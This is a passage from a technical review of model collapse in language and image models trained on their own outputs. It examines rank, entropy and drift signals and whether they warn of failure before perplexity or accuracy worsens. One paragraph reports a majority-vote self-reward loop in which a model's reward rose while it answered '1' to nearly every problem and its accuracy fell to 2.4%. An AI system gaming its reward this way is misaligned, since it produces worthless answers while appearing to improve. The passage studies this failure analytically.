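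Correcting this bias does not stop the decline. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) divide by n − 1 instead of n, which keeps the expected variance constant. They prove that the variance still goes to zero in practically every run, over a number of rounds roughly proportional to n. It shrinks because errors multiply from round to round. If the variance rises by 50% in one round and falls by 50% in the next, it ends at 75% of its original value, although the average change was zero.

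The average over many runs can therefore be misleading. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, consider a Gaussian whose mean is known. The chance that its estimated variance is below any positive threshold approaches one, yet the average squared error of the estimate grows without limit. A few runs with enormous variance dominate the average, while the variance shrinks in almost all the others.

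All of this concerns spread, which is different from rank. Turgeman and Tirer show that with many dimensions, one fit to n samples multiplies the expected covariance by (n − 1)/n in every direction, so its effective rank and participation ratio don't change.

A single run behaves differently. *Context Collapse* (2026) gives the exact update for a Gaussian with covariance Σ and n samples:

Σ_new = Σ^(1/2) W Σ^(1/2) / n,

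where W is a random matrix that on average stretches every direction equally but in any one draw does not. These distortions accumulate. They are the same sampling error that biases the participation ratio in a small anchor set, except that here each round's estimate becomes the truth for the next. If both n and the participation ratio (PR) are large, the formula from Chun and colleagues then implies

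1 / PR after t rounds ≈ 1 / PR at the start + t/n.

With 3,000 samples per round, the participation ratio falls from 100 to about 75 after ten rounds, while the expected total variance falls by only 0.3%. Rank is therefore a much more sensitive signal in this model. However, a language model does not re-estimate every direction from scratch each round, so the calculation is a poor guide to how fast its rank would fall.

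Sampling does the most damage to rare content. Suresh and colleagues also study a model that only counts words. Their formulas imply that a word has about a 16% chance of surviving ten rounds if it appeared once in the original text, about 82% if it appeared ten times, and almost 100% if it appeared a hundred times. Their bounds also held in experiments with models that count short word sequences and were trained on a million generated tokens per round.

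In Liu's experiment, question marks fell by 92% over ten rounds of training GPT-2. If tokens were independent draws, one that occurred 1,000 times per round would typically drift by about 10% over that period, so the drop must have had some systematic cause beyond chance.

More data slows or stops the sampling losses. Xu and colleagues show that in a loop that discards its old data, the number of samples must grow faster than linearly with the number of rounds to prevent collapse, and faster still if the estimates are biased. In their example of estimating a mean, doubling the sample each round is enough to keep the error from ever exceeding twice that of the first fit. Turgeman and Tirer prove that if the loop instead keeps all its old data, the expected loss of variance never exceeds twice its first-round value, even if all the new data are generated.

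### Uneven copying

Song and colleagues describe a systematic form of narrowing. They assume that retraining changes the covariance of the points that represent the training programs by a linear rule:

Σ_(t+1) = A Σ_t Aᵀ.

The matrix A describes how one round stretches or shrinks each direction. In the simplest case, A is symmetric and its main axes match those of the starting covariance. If A multiplies lengths along axis i by aᵢ, the variance along that axis after t rounds is its starting value times aᵢ^(2t), so small differences between the multipliers compound over the rounds.

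Take four directions that each start with a variance of 1, and multipliers of 1, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8:

| Round | Effective rank | Participation ratio | Top-1 variance | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 25% | 4.00 |
| 1 | 3.95 | 3.90 | 30% | 3.35 |
| 5 | 3.21 | 2.83 | 49% | 2.05 |
| 10 | 2.35 | 1.95 | 67% | 1.49 |

The effective rank falls by about 1% in the first round, which would be easy to miss, and by 41% over ten rounds. It eventually approaches 1.

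The main text of the paper states the result for any A, by raising A's singular values (its stretching factors) to the power t, but the appendix restricts it to the symmetric case with matching axes. The restriction matters because raising the singular values to a power works only if A stretches each direction without turning it toward another. A matrix that doubles the first coordinate, halves the second and then swaps them has singular values 2 and 0.5, but applying it twice returns every point to where it started, so the variance never concentrates permanently.

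Even in that case, effective rank may not fall steadily. Suppose the multipliers are the same, but the four directions start with variances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the best-preserved direction is the smallest. The effective rank then rises from 3.60 to 3.92 by round three, because the shrinking directions start out as the large ones, before falling to 3.02 by round ten. An operator who watched only the first three rounds would wrongly conclude that the representation was getting richer.

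Shrinking the variance by the same factor in every direction would reduce spread without affecting rank. Sampling at a temperature below 1, which makes likely outputs even likelier, does this to a Gaussian. A temperature of 0.8 multiplies the variance by 0.8 each round, leaving about 11% after ten rounds. This is much faster than the loss from finite samples.

Original data limits the decline here as well. If 10% of each round's data comes from the original distribution, and the two sources have the same average, the effective rank in the table's example settles at about 3.5 instead of approaching 1.

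The recursion shows what uneven copying would do, but not that uneven copying happens. Song and colleagues call the recursion a local approximation and do not derive A from how a network trains. An operator could estimate the multipliers from a real loop's outputs and check whether they stay the same between rounds. If they change, applying the same multipliers for ten rounds would predict little.

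### From narrower data to narrower hidden states

None of these theories shows that a network's hidden states on a fixed anchor set would narrow. The self-distillation theorem assumes fixed features, the Gaussian model has no hidden layers, and Song and colleagues use a fixed map from programs to points. Linking narrower training data to narrower hidden states requires a further argument.

The usual proposed explanation is that training maintains only the distinctions that help predict the training data. If the data no longer contain questions, training no longer rewards the network for separating questions from statements. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, could then erode the unused distinction, but only slowly. At a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay setting of 0.1, which are ordinary values for fine-tuning, an unused weight loses about 1.5%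 of its size over 15,000 steps, the total length of Song and colleagues' five rounds. Updates that serve other content could overwrite the distinction sooner, or might not affect it. It is not clear from theory which will happen, and different layers could well behave differently.

### Would the narrowing come before the visible failure?

One reason to expect representation collapse to appear before average scores worsen is that common content dominates those averages. Suppose questions make up 1% of a test text, and the model's loss is 3.00 on both the questions and the rest. After self-training, the loss on questions rises to 4.00 while the loss on the rest falls to 2.98. The average improves slightly, to 2.99. An anchor set in which questions make up a quarter of the inputs would give the damage far more weight.

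Decision rules can also hide gradual change. Suppose a model answers a rare kind of question correctly as long as the relevant component stays above 0.1. With the fixed penalty in the earlier table, the weak component halves each round, from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.125. Accuracy on these questions doesn't change until round four, when the component drops to 0.063 and the answers become wrong. Tracking the component therefore gives earlier warning than accuracy does, but not necessarily earlier than other output checks, since the probabilities the model gives to its answers might reveal the same decline.

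In self-distillation, the components shrink from the first round, while test accuracy is still rising. Accuracy can rise because the weak components carry noise as well as rare content. In Mobahi and colleagues' example of eleven noisy points from a sine wave, the fit first improves, then becomes too flat, and collapses after four rounds. A warning based on shrinking components would come before the damage, but also during the rounds that helped. It would have to identify when useful simplification becomes harmful, which shrinkage alone does not show.

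A model can also fail without narrowing. Xu and colleagues' simplest example estimates only the mean of a Gaussian and keeps its variance at 1. The estimated mean drifts further from the true mean each round, with an expected squared error of t/n after t rounds, so the model gets steadily worse while its spread and rank stay the same. Only a measure of drift could detect this. In a language model, the last step from hidden states to token probabilities could also change on its own. If training lowered the output weights for the question mark, the model would stop generating questions even though its hidden states still distinguished them perfectly. The output would then change before the hidden states, which might never change.

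The damage may also be too small to show up in a measure of rank. Suppose that 100 directions share 99.9% of the variance equally, and that a rare construction depends on one more direction with the remaining 0.1%. Losing that direction lowers the effective rank from 100.3 to 100. A drop this small would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between checkpoints.

Finally, training can add directions as well as remove them. A loop that teaches a model a new answer format or a new kind of problem may create distinctions that were absent from the reference model. If ten equally strong directions vanish and ten others of the same strength appear, the effective rank stays the same despite the loss. Measuring each kind of anchor text separately would help detect the loss only if the gains and losses occurred on different kinds of text.

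## What has been observed inside models trained repeatedly on their own outputs?

Self-training changes a language model's hidden states more than the same amount of training on human text does. It is less clear whether self-training also narrows them, because the best-controlled language-model study measured drift rather than rank, and a longer study found narrowing but examined only the output text. The clearest fall in rank inside a network was observed in an image generator.

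### Two language models and their controls

Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, ran self-training loops on two language models, Pythia-160M (about 160 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion). In each of five generations, the current model generated about 5.1 million tokens and then trained on them for one pass. No human text entered the loop. The model sampled from its full range of next tokens at a temperature of 1, so the sampling settings did not cut off rare words.

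Each loop had a matched control that trained on a fresh slice of the Pile, a large collection of text, at every generation. Pythia's perplexity on held-out human text started at 23.2. By generation 5, it had risen to about 30 in the control, which trained on no machine-written text, and to about 64 in the self-trained model, or 2.13 times the control's. Comparing the self-trained model with the starting model would have given a ratio of about 2.8, which includes damage that further training on human text also causes. Gemma's control improved over the five generations, and its self-trained model ended with 1.46 times the control's perplexity.

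Gupte and colleagues also set weight decay to zero, so the slow shrinkage of unused weights cannot explain any changes they found inside the models.

### What a frozen sparse autoencoder can detect

Their main instrument was a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few entries from a long dictionary of directions. Researchers use these dictionaries to interpret language models, because a single entry often corresponds to something recognisable, such as a topic or a language. For a hidden state h, the autoencoder computes strengths z₁, z₂, and so on, most of them zero, and rebuilds the state as

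h ≈ b + Σ zᵢdᵢ,

where the dᵢ are the dictionary's directions and b is a constant offset. Pythia's hidden states have 768 numbers, and its dictionaries had 4,096, 16,384 or 65,536 entries. Three measures describe the fit: the mean squared error of the rebuilt states, the share of their variance that the autoencoder recovers, and the average number of entries it uses per token.

The team trained an autoencoder on the original model's hidden states, froze it and applied it to each later checkpoint. For this measurement, the models read ordinary web text, which served as an anchor set, instead of their own outputs. A worse fit means that a later model's hidden states have moved to regions the autoencoder represents poorly. The reported figure, called damage, is the difference in fit between the model and the control at the same generation.

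A simpler, linear autoencoder shows how this test can miss a collapse. It keeps the k directions in which the cloud of hidden states varies most, and its error is the variance in the directions it discards. Suppose a two-dimensional cloud has variances of 4 and 1 along its axes, and k is 1. The autoencoder keeps the first axis, so its error is 1. If the cloud then turns by a right angle, the frozen autoencoder still keeps the old axis and its error rises to 4, although the effective rank is unchanged. If the original cloud instead keeps its orientation while its smaller variance shrinks to zero, it collapses onto a line and the error falls to zero.

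A frozen autoencoder can therefore fit a collapsed representation better than a healthy one. Gupte and colleagues prove that, in the linear case, the extra error from using an old dictionary depends on how far the leading directions have turned. A change in the eigenvalues alone need not cause any extra error. A worsening fit is evidence of drift, but it does not show whether the rank rose or fell.

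### What changed, and what refitting restored

In Pythia, where the team examined the eighth of twelve layers, the frozen autoencoder's fit worsened steadily relative to the control on all three measures and for every dictionary size and design. The largest dictionary fared worst. In Gemma, the result depended on the layer. Layer 5 hardly changed, layer 12 developed a moderate gap, and layer 19 developed a large one that kept growing. Someone monitoring only layer 5 would have missed the larger changes in the later layers. One possible reason for the difference is that early layers mostly process word-level structure, which human and machine text share, but the experiments do not test this.

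The team then trained the autoencoder further on each later model's hidden states. This removed most of the gap in both error and recovered variance in Pythia, and nearly all of it in Gemma, though some configurations still needed more dictionary entries per token than the control did. So the hidden states had moved, but a dictionary of the same size could still describe them about as well as it described the control's. This does not rule out narrowing, since hidden states that span a narrower range are, if anything, easier to reconstruct.

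Refitting helped the individual entries less. The team trained simple classifiers on the autoencoder's output for 35 tasks, such as identifying the language of a text, the profession in a biography or the sentiment of a product review. Classifiers that could use every entry did about as well on the self-trained Pythia as on its control. Those limited to the best one, two or five entries did worse, the gap widened over the generations, and refitting did not close it. The information was still in the layer but had spread over more entries.

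A rotation can have this effect without destroying any information. If a signal lies entirely on one of two coordinates and the axes turn by 45 degrees, each new coordinate carries part of it. A classifier restricted to one coordinate then loses some of the signal, even though the two together still carry all of it. In Gemma, however, refitting repaired most of the loss. Two further tests switched off chosen entries and checked how the classifiers responded, with mixed results in both models.

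The success of the full classifiers suggests only that the models still represent common distinctions. None of the 35 tasks tests the kind of rare grammar that disappeared from GPT-2's output in Liu's experiment, so the study cannot show whether a model still represents constructions it no longer produces.

The evidence also comes from only one training run per model and condition. The error bars show variation across repeated fits of the autoencoder, not across repeated self-training loops. Gemma was trained in a low-precision number format that can round very small updates to zero, so its smaller perplexity gap is weak evidence that larger models are more robust.

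The internal gap and the perplexity gap both widen over the five generations, but Gupte and colleagues do not test which opens first, so their results do not show whether the internal gap could serve as an early warning. A routine check of perplexity on held-out human text was enough to reveal the damage. *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) tracked representation drift between successive generations and is more directly relevant to the timing.

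### Fifty generations, measured from the outside

Five generations may be too few to show how a self-training loop ends. Gu and colleagues ran one for 50, using OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters, and about 1,000 64-token passages of technical documentation. In each generation, the current model wrote a continuation of each passage, and the next model trained on those continuations for five passes. In one version, each new model started from the original OPT-125M, so only the data carried over between generations. In the other, each new model started from the previous generation's weights.

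After each generation, OPT-125M answered a fixed set of prompts several times, and the team computed the log-determinant from the 384-dimensional vectors that a frozen sentence encoder produced for the answers. This measures the variety of the output text rather than of the model's hidden states, which could have narrowed earlier, later or not at all.

The table gives the change in the log-determinant since generation 0.

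| Generation | Restart from the original model | Carry weights forward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −51 | −51 |
| 5 | −139 | −127 |
| 10 | −150 | −589 |
| 16 | −169 | −266 |
| 20 | −136 | −1,223 |
| 34 | −152 | −1,323 |
| 35 | −159 | −305 |
| 36 | −147 | −1,285 |
| 42 | −152 | −2,192 |
| 50 | −151 | −1,537 |

Dividing by 384 gives the average change per direction. A final value of −151 means the typical (geometric mean) eigenvalue fell by about a third, and −1,537 means it fell by 98%. The restarted loop lost most of its variety in the first five generations. After that it moved between −108 and −181 with no clear trend, so describing its contraction as gradual is accurate only for the beginning. The two versions had almost the same value at generation 5, so an experiment that stopped there would have found no advantage in restarting.

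The later difference is large, but self-generated data may not be the only cause. By generation 50, the model that kept its weights had trained for 250 passes, and the restarted model for only five. Neither version has a control trained on real text, so the effect of the extra training on short passages is unknown.

Gu and colleagues report one series of values for each version, and the second series is erratic. It recovers more than half of its losses between generations 11 and 16. At generation 35 it jumps by about 1,000, then immediately drops back. A model is unlikely to regain most of its variety for a single generation, so some of this may be a measurement artefact.

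A second measure in the same study also indicates that the number of usable answers probably changed during the run. This measure compares each eigenvalue with a safety margin equal to the number of answers left out of the calculation. In the carried-forward loop, the measure jumps by more than 1,900 at generation 19. Because each vector has a length of at most 1 and there are no more than about 200 prompts, the formula could hardly produce such a jump unless the number of answers left out had dropped to zero.

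Simpler checks also detected the loss of variety. The share of two-word sequences that were distinct fell from 0.73 to 0.33 in the restarted loop and from 0.72 to 0.25 in the other. However, Gu and colleagues report that the log-determinant moved before another measure of repetition did. In the restarted loop, the log-determinant for answers to creative prompts ended at −232, while the values for the four other prompt types ended between −51 and −81. The comparison is rough because the groups differ in size, but it is a reason to include open-ended prompts in any fixed test set.

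### Image generators

An image generator gives a more direct view of rank inside a network. A one-step generator turns a list of random numbers into an image in a single pass. Its Jacobian is a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. The Jacobian's singular values measure how strongly the output responds to input changes in different directions, and their effective rank is roughly the number of independent ways a small input change can alter the image. If a generator has two inputs and singular values of 1 and 1, its effective rank is 2. If the second value drops to 0.1, the effective rank falls to 1.36, and most small input changes alter the image in nearly the same way.

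In *Improving Generative Model Self-Training with Geometrically Modified Outputs*, Batsell, Walker and Baraniuk (2026) took such a generator, a MeanFlow model trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and fine-tuned it on 30,000 of its own images. They computed the effective rank at the same 16 random inputs throughout fine-tuning, the equivalent of an anchor set, and found that it collapsed. This confirmed the result of their earlier workshop paper, *A Geometric Perspective on Recursive Synthetic Training*, which also found that the quality of the singular vectors deteriorated.

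The confirming experiment covers only one generation, because the updated model never produced a new batch of training images. It also lacks a matched run on real images, so fine-tuning on a small set of images could have caused part of the fall.

The Jacobian's rank also differs from the rank of a cloud of hidden states, because the Jacobian describes the network's response around one input, while the covariance describes the whole cloud. A curve that winds through a hundred dimensions has a single direction at every point, yet its participation ratio can be high. Conversely, small wrinkles can add local directions while hardly affecting the participation ratio, which is why *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models* (2026) pairs that ratio with an estimate of local dimension based on the distances between neighbouring points. A fall in Jacobian rank therefore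 does not guarantee a fall in effective rank on an anchor set.

There is some evidence that the concentration is connected to the damage. A method called Neon fine-tunes a copy of a generator on its own images and then moves the original weights in the opposite direction:

new weights = (1 + w) × original − w × fine-tuned,

where w sets the size of the step. Batsell and colleagues applied it to a generator called IMM and measured the results by FID, a distance between generated and real images for which lower is better. Ordinary Neon lowered the FID from 8.34 to 7.32. They then altered the training images to exaggerate the leading singular direction at the expense of the others, and the FID fell to 6.25. On the MeanFlow model, random noise of the same size did not work as well. If the concentration had nothing to do with the damage, exaggerating it would be an odd way to produce a better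 example of what to avoid. This is indirect evidence, however, and it has no bearing on whether the rank falls before the images get worse.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Self-Consuming Diffusion Models with Latent Space Filtering*, studied diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise in many steps. They trained models for six generations on handwritten digits and on faces, with 1,000 images per generation. A clustering algorithm sorted the images into groups, and a score then measured how much the groups' representations overlapped:

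score = Σ ‖M_c‖ − ‖M‖.

Here M_c holds the representations of group c, M holds the representations of all groups, and ‖·‖ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. For two groups that each contain one vector of length 1, the score is 0 if the vectors are at right angles and 0.59 if they are identical. At each noise level, the score rose over the generations in both datasets, so the groups became harder to tell apart.

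Like the OPT-125M experiment, this one measures outputs. Cai and colleagues passed every generation's images through the encoder of the first model, which had seen only real data, so the rise in the score reflects changes in the images. A low score goes with groups that each occupy few directions, so the real images had low rank within each group, and self-training raised it. An alarm designed to flag only falling rank could therefore miss this kind of degradation.

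The signal was also much weaker in mixed data. When the team pooled real images with images from several generations, a batch's score correlated only weakly with the average generation of its images. Discarding the worst-scoring batches stabilised training little better than discarding batches at random.

### Loops that train on votes and self-given rewards

No published study appears to have measured the rank of hidden states in a loop that trains on majority votes or on rewards the model gives itself. This gap matters because these loops can fail abruptly. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), majority-vote training led Qwen3-1.7B-Base to answer "1" to almost every mathematics problem. Its average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of problems whose answer is 1. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement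 Learning* (2026) describes a similar run on competition problems, in which the share of votes for the most common answer approached 100% as accuracy fell to zero.

Most measurements in this literature are taken from model outputs. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks the leading answer's share of the vote and how often the leading answer changes. *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026) plots training as a path through three dimensions, each the average entropy for one group of tokens. These entropies describe the model's next-token probabilities, not the geometry of its layers.

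It is hard to guess what the hidden states would show. To answer "1" every time, a model only has to produce the same token at the answer position, so its hidden states for the problems themselves could remain as varied as before. A measurement at the answer position might therefore show the collapse clearly, while an average over the whole text might miss it. But the measurement at the answer position might add no information beyond a count of the answers.

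An existing experiment could be extended to test whether training on majority votes narrows a model's hidden states more than training on true answers does. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) trains one model on each kind of reward, with the same configuration and 256 problems per step, and compares the resulting updates. Its runs last only 26 steps, probably too few for a late collapse like the one Shafayat and colleagues saw after several hundred. The extension would use longer runs and pass one anchor set through both series of checkpoints to compare their hidden states.

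## Do the internal changes come before the visible failures?

The best evidence that a warning sign can precede visible failure comes from small self-training loops in which the model's uncertainty about the next token fell about two generations before its perplexity rose sharply. The length of that lead depends heavily on the study's threshold for visible failure, and next-token uncertainty is a property of the model's outputs, not its internal representations. No published experiment appears to have shown effective rank falling before visible failure in a language-model loop.

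### An entropy alarm and a perplexity alarm

In *Silent Collapse*, Zhang (2026) trained a small language model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by larger models. Generation 0 trained only on the original stories. The planned share of the model's own text in the training data then rose to 25%, 50% and 75%, and was 100% from generation 4 onwards. At each generation, Zhang ran the same 2,000 prompts, called the anchor set, through the model and recorded the entropy of its next-token predictions.

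"Hidden contraction" starts at the first generation in which entropy is below half its initial value. "Visible collapse" starts at the first generation in which perplexity on held-out text exceeds five times its lowest value so far and stays above that threshold. Across five runs with different random seeds, the median onset was generation 4 for hidden contraction and generation 6 for visible collapse. Zhang reports that hidden contraction came first in all five runs.

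The quartiles in the same paragraph contradict this. They are 4 and 6 for the hidden onset, and 6 and 6 for the visible one. With five runs, the upper quartile is usually the fourth value in order, so two runs had a hidden onset at generation 6 or later, while at most one had a visible onset after generation 6. The entropy rule therefore gave no lead in at least one run. The hidden-onset rule can also make the warning look earlier, because where entropy alone was "ambiguous", Zhang took the earlier of the entropy date and the date from a second signal.

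Mathematically, we should expect entropy to fall before perplexity on real text rises much. The TinyStories model sampled its text at a temperature of 0.7. Suppose one word follows a phrase 80% of the time in real text and another follows it 20% of the time, and the model starts with exactly these probabilities. Sampling at 0.7 changes them to 88% and 12%. If the next model copies those samples perfectly, sampling from it at 0.7 gives 94% and 6%. Entropy falls from 0.50 to 0.37 after the first round and to 0.22 after the second, which is less than half its starting value. Perplexity on real text is only 2.5% above its starting value after the first round and 13% above it after the second. Loss is at its minimum when the model matches real text, so a small departure in any direction barely raises it, but entropy changes in proportion to the departure.

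The example also shows how much the sampling settings contribute, since entropy halves in two rounds without any training error. Zhang's loop also cut off the least likely words, which speeds up the fall, while the real stories in the early mixtures slow it down. The median alarm came at generation 4, the first planned without real text, so the timing may reflect the schedule as much as the model.

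### The GPT-2 run, generation by generation

Zhang repeated the experiment with GPT-2 on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and published the values for every generation. The "open loop" run below had no correction mechanism, while the other run kept 10% real data in the mixture.

| Generation | Entropy, open loop | Perplexity, open loop | Entropy, 10% real | Perplexity, 10% real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
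| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 1 | 3.07 | 25.7 | 2.15 | 27.8 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 | 1.71 | 34.0 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 74.7 | 1.79 | 33.6 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 102.5 | 1.87 | 33.3 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 130.0 | 1.98 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

In the open loop, the entropy rule fires at generation 4, when entropy drops to 1.25, below 1.74, half its starting value. By then perplexity has more than doubled, from its low of 23.0 to 50.1. The visible-collapse rule requires a perplexity above 115, so it fires only at generation 7, which gives a lead of three generations under Zhang's rules. The lead would be zero if visible failure were defined as a doubling of perplexity, and if it were defined as a 5% rise, perplexity would have signaled failure at generation 3, one generation before entropy.

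A fivefold rise in perplexity is a very late threshold for failure. In the experiment by Gupte and colleagues, the self-trained Pythia model ended with 2.13 times the perplexity of its matched control, and damage of that size would not meet the threshold. Still, Zhang's two thresholds are closer than they look. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a fivefold rise adds 1.61 to the loss, while halving GPT-2's entropy lowers the entropy by 1.74. But changes of the same size need not be equally serious, or equally rare in a healthy run.

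The run with 10% real data tests that last point. Its entropy falls below half its starting value at generation 2, which triggers the alarm. Perplexity peaks at 34.0 one generation later, then recovers to 29.7, slightly better than at the start. Judged by perplexity, this was a false alarm. The run did not collapse, but it may well have lost some rare content, since its entropy ended 36% below the start and its perplexity never returned to the 27.8 of generation 1.

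A fairer comparison sets both alarms to be equally strict. Zhang's table includes another run that did not collapse, in which a controller cut the synthetic share as entropy fell. To avoid a false alarm in either of the runs that did not collapse, the entropy alarm must fire only when entropy is below about 48% of its starting value, and the perplexity alarm only when perplexity has risen about 23% over its lowest value so far. With these thresholds, both alarms fire at generation 4 in the open loop, and the lead disappears. This shows that the published lead of three generations comes from the choice of thresholds. It does not prove that entropy has no lead, because the calculation uses one run per condition and thresholds chosen after the fact.

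The early part of the open loop is ambiguous too. Between generations 0 and 2, entropy fell by 24% while perplexity improved, the pattern Zhang calls silent collapse. However, entropy fell much less at generation 1 than in the run with 10% real data, so the open loop probably followed the same rising schedule as TinyStories and was still training mostly on real Wikipedia text. Fine-tuning on real text from the same source normally lowers both perplexity and entropy. A matched control trained only on real text would show how much of the fall was ordinary learning, but Zhang's comparison runs don't include one.

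Entropy adds information that a single perplexity reading lacks. Perplexity is about 25 at both generation 1 and generation 3, but entropy drops from 3.07 to 2.12, so the later model is much more confident without predicting any better. Zhang argues from cases like this that models with the same perplexity can be in very different states. An operator who kept the whole perplexity curve could also tell these two models apart, because perplexity is falling at generation 1 and rising at generation 3.

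### The signal from the hidden states

Predictive entropy requires access to the model's probabilities, but not to its hidden states. Zhang's internal signal is the step drift of the average hidden state. With z_g as the next-to-last layer's output at generation g, averaged over the anchor set, the drift is

‖z_g − z_(g−1)‖² / ‖z_(g−1)‖²,

smoothed over a window of generations. Zhang treats a fall in this quantity as the warning: each generation moves the average less than the one before.

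This does not measure representation collapse, because the average can move without any change in how the representations are spread around it. Zhang names effective rank as a subject for future work.

A slowdown in drift can also occur without degradation. Training that is converging normally takes smaller and smaller steps. In this experiment, the mixture of real and synthetic text also changed every generation until the fourth and then stayed constant, so the hidden states would be expected to change less afterwards. A slowdown is consistent with Gupte and colleagues' finding that the mismatch with the original model kept growing, because a model can move further from its starting point in ever smaller steps. Zhang's rule combines the drift date with the entropy date, so the published onsets do not show how early the drift signal alone would have been.

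Zhang also tested an image classifier that labelled 5,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10 and trained on its own labels for 25 generations. Entropy again fell before accuracy did. But Zhang sharpened the labels at a temperature of 0.1 before each round, which turns a 60–40 split between two categories into 98–2. Training on such labels lowers entropy almost at once, whatever happens to accuracy later, so entropy was almost certain to fall first.

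### Spread against repetition

Gu and colleagues raise a narrower question of timing: whether the spread of a model's output embeddings shrinks before the text becomes repetitive. Their 50-generation loop with OPT-125M provides the data. As a measure of repetition they use the concentration of short word sequences,

Σ pⱼ²,

where pⱼ is the share of all sequences that are sequence j. A text with 1,000 equally common sequences scores 0.001, and one that repeats a single sequence scores 1. When the model carried its weights forward, the score rose from 0.0001 to 0.097. Gu and colleagues observe that the log-determinant (their measure of spread) dropped early, while concentration rose gradually and spiked later. They conclude that the log-determinant can serve as the earlier indicator.

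The comparison depends on how the curves are scaled. Each curve is rescaled so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. The log-determinant is already a logarithm, so proportional changes early in the run are easy to see. Concentration is plotted on a linear scale, where a hundredfold increase from 0.0001 to 0.01 would take up only about a tenth of the plot's height and could look flat. Plotting the logarithm of concentration would be a fairer test, and it might move the apparent start of repetition much earlier.

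Gu and colleagues also report a rank correlation of about −0.69 between the two series in that loop, so generations with a lower log-determinant tended to have more concentrated text. The two measures broadly agree, but the correlation doesn't show which one changed first. For example, if spread goes 0, −1, −2, −3, −3, −3 over six generations while repetition goes 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, spread changes first and the rank correlation is −0.87. If repetition instead goes 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 3 and spread goes 0, 0, 0, −1, −2, −3, repetition changes first, but the correlation is still −0.87. This happens because a correlation pairs values from the same generation and stays the same when the two series swap roles.

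A simpler count, the share of two-word sequences that are distinct, tracks the log-determinant closely in only one of the two versions of the loop. When each generation restarts from the original model, their ordinary correlation is 0.93, so the simple count carries nearly the same information. When the weights carry over, the correlation is −0.17. The log-determinant could therefore be useful in the second version for detecting something different, though not for detecting it sooner.

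Gu and colleagues deliberately excluded perplexity, so their study doesn't show when quality fell. It also has no control on real text, so it can't show whether the early drop in the log-determinant was a sign of damage.

### Does a change in rank come before a new ability?

Research on how models gain abilities shows rank and timing more clearly, although the models are improving rather than degrading. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) trained models of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks such as copying, sorting and multiplication. Billa tracked RankMe (effective rank computed from singular values) on 200 examples of each task, at up to 256 checkpoints per run. A model counted as having acquired a task once its accuracy stayed at 50% or above for three checkpoints in a row.

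Rank collapsed early in training and then recovered. In all 54 combinations of hard task (addition, modular arithmetic or multiplication), model size and random seed, rank reached its lowest point before the model learned the task. This held for any accuracy threshold between 30% and 70% for counting a task as learned.

The timing of the collapse made this perfect record hard to avoid. Rank collapsed within roughly the first 1,000 steps for every task in every model, whereas the hard tasks at medium difficulty took between 2,600 and 6,900 steps to learn. Easy tasks, which the models learned during the collapse, mostly showed no lead. To count as a warning, the collapse would also have to be absent when no ability follows. But in the main run, the smallest model's rank collapsed in the same way even though it never learned to multiply two-digit numbers. Billa leaves that case out of the count.

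The larger language models show the same pattern. Pythia-2.8B reached 50% on a logical-deduction task only at step 143,000. Its rank on those prompts had hit bottom at step 32 and recovered by step 1,000, and Billa puts the lead at about 49,000 steps. In Pythia-410M, rank also hit bottom at step 32, but accuracy peaked at 28% and later fell to 4%. The early collapse and recovery would have correctly predicted the ability in Pythia-2.8B but not in Pythia-410M.

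The order also depends on how behaviour is measured. Billa repeated the analysis with the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, and counted a task as acquired once the logarithm of this probability had covered a set fraction of its eventual rise. For the 85-million-parameter model, rank reached its low point before the task was acquired in 0% of hard cases when that fraction was a quarter, 22% at half, 78% at three quarters and 100% at nine tenths. Billa objects that at the halfway mark accuracy is typically 15% or less, so the model cannot yet do the task. That is a fair defence of the accuracy threshold, but for early warning it matters that the probability was already rising before rank reached its low point.

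A further experiment tested whether the hidden states contain an answer before the model can give it. Simple classifiers trained on the hidden states often succeeded where the model still failed. In the smallest model, just before it learned to copy five tokens, the classifier was right 81% of the time while the model's accuracy was 0%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the classifier predicts one token at a time and the model has to get the whole answer right. If errors were independent, 81% per token would mean only about 35% of five-token answers were correct, which is still above the model's 0% but much closer to it. Billa also froze individual layers during the collapse to test whether the collapse caused the later learning, but the results varied from seed to seed.

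### A topological index

Kalinowski (2026), in *Monitoring Neural Training with Topology*, goes beyond spread and drift to measure the shape of the cloud of embeddings. The method links each point to its nearest neighbours and fills in the groups of points that are all linked to one another. It then counts the separate pieces, loops and cavities in the resulting structure. A "collapse index" combines the loss of these features with measures of how unstable the structure is from one epoch (a full pass over the training data) to the next. The instability measures get most of the weight.

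Kalinowski fine-tuned three text encoders to rate how similar two sentences are, for 30 epochs with three seeds. For two of the encoders, the index seemed to change about four to five epochs before performance declined. It also changed about 1.4 epochs before IsoScore, a measure of how evenly the variance is spread across directions. If that held up, changes in shape would be an earlier signal than changes in the spectrum.

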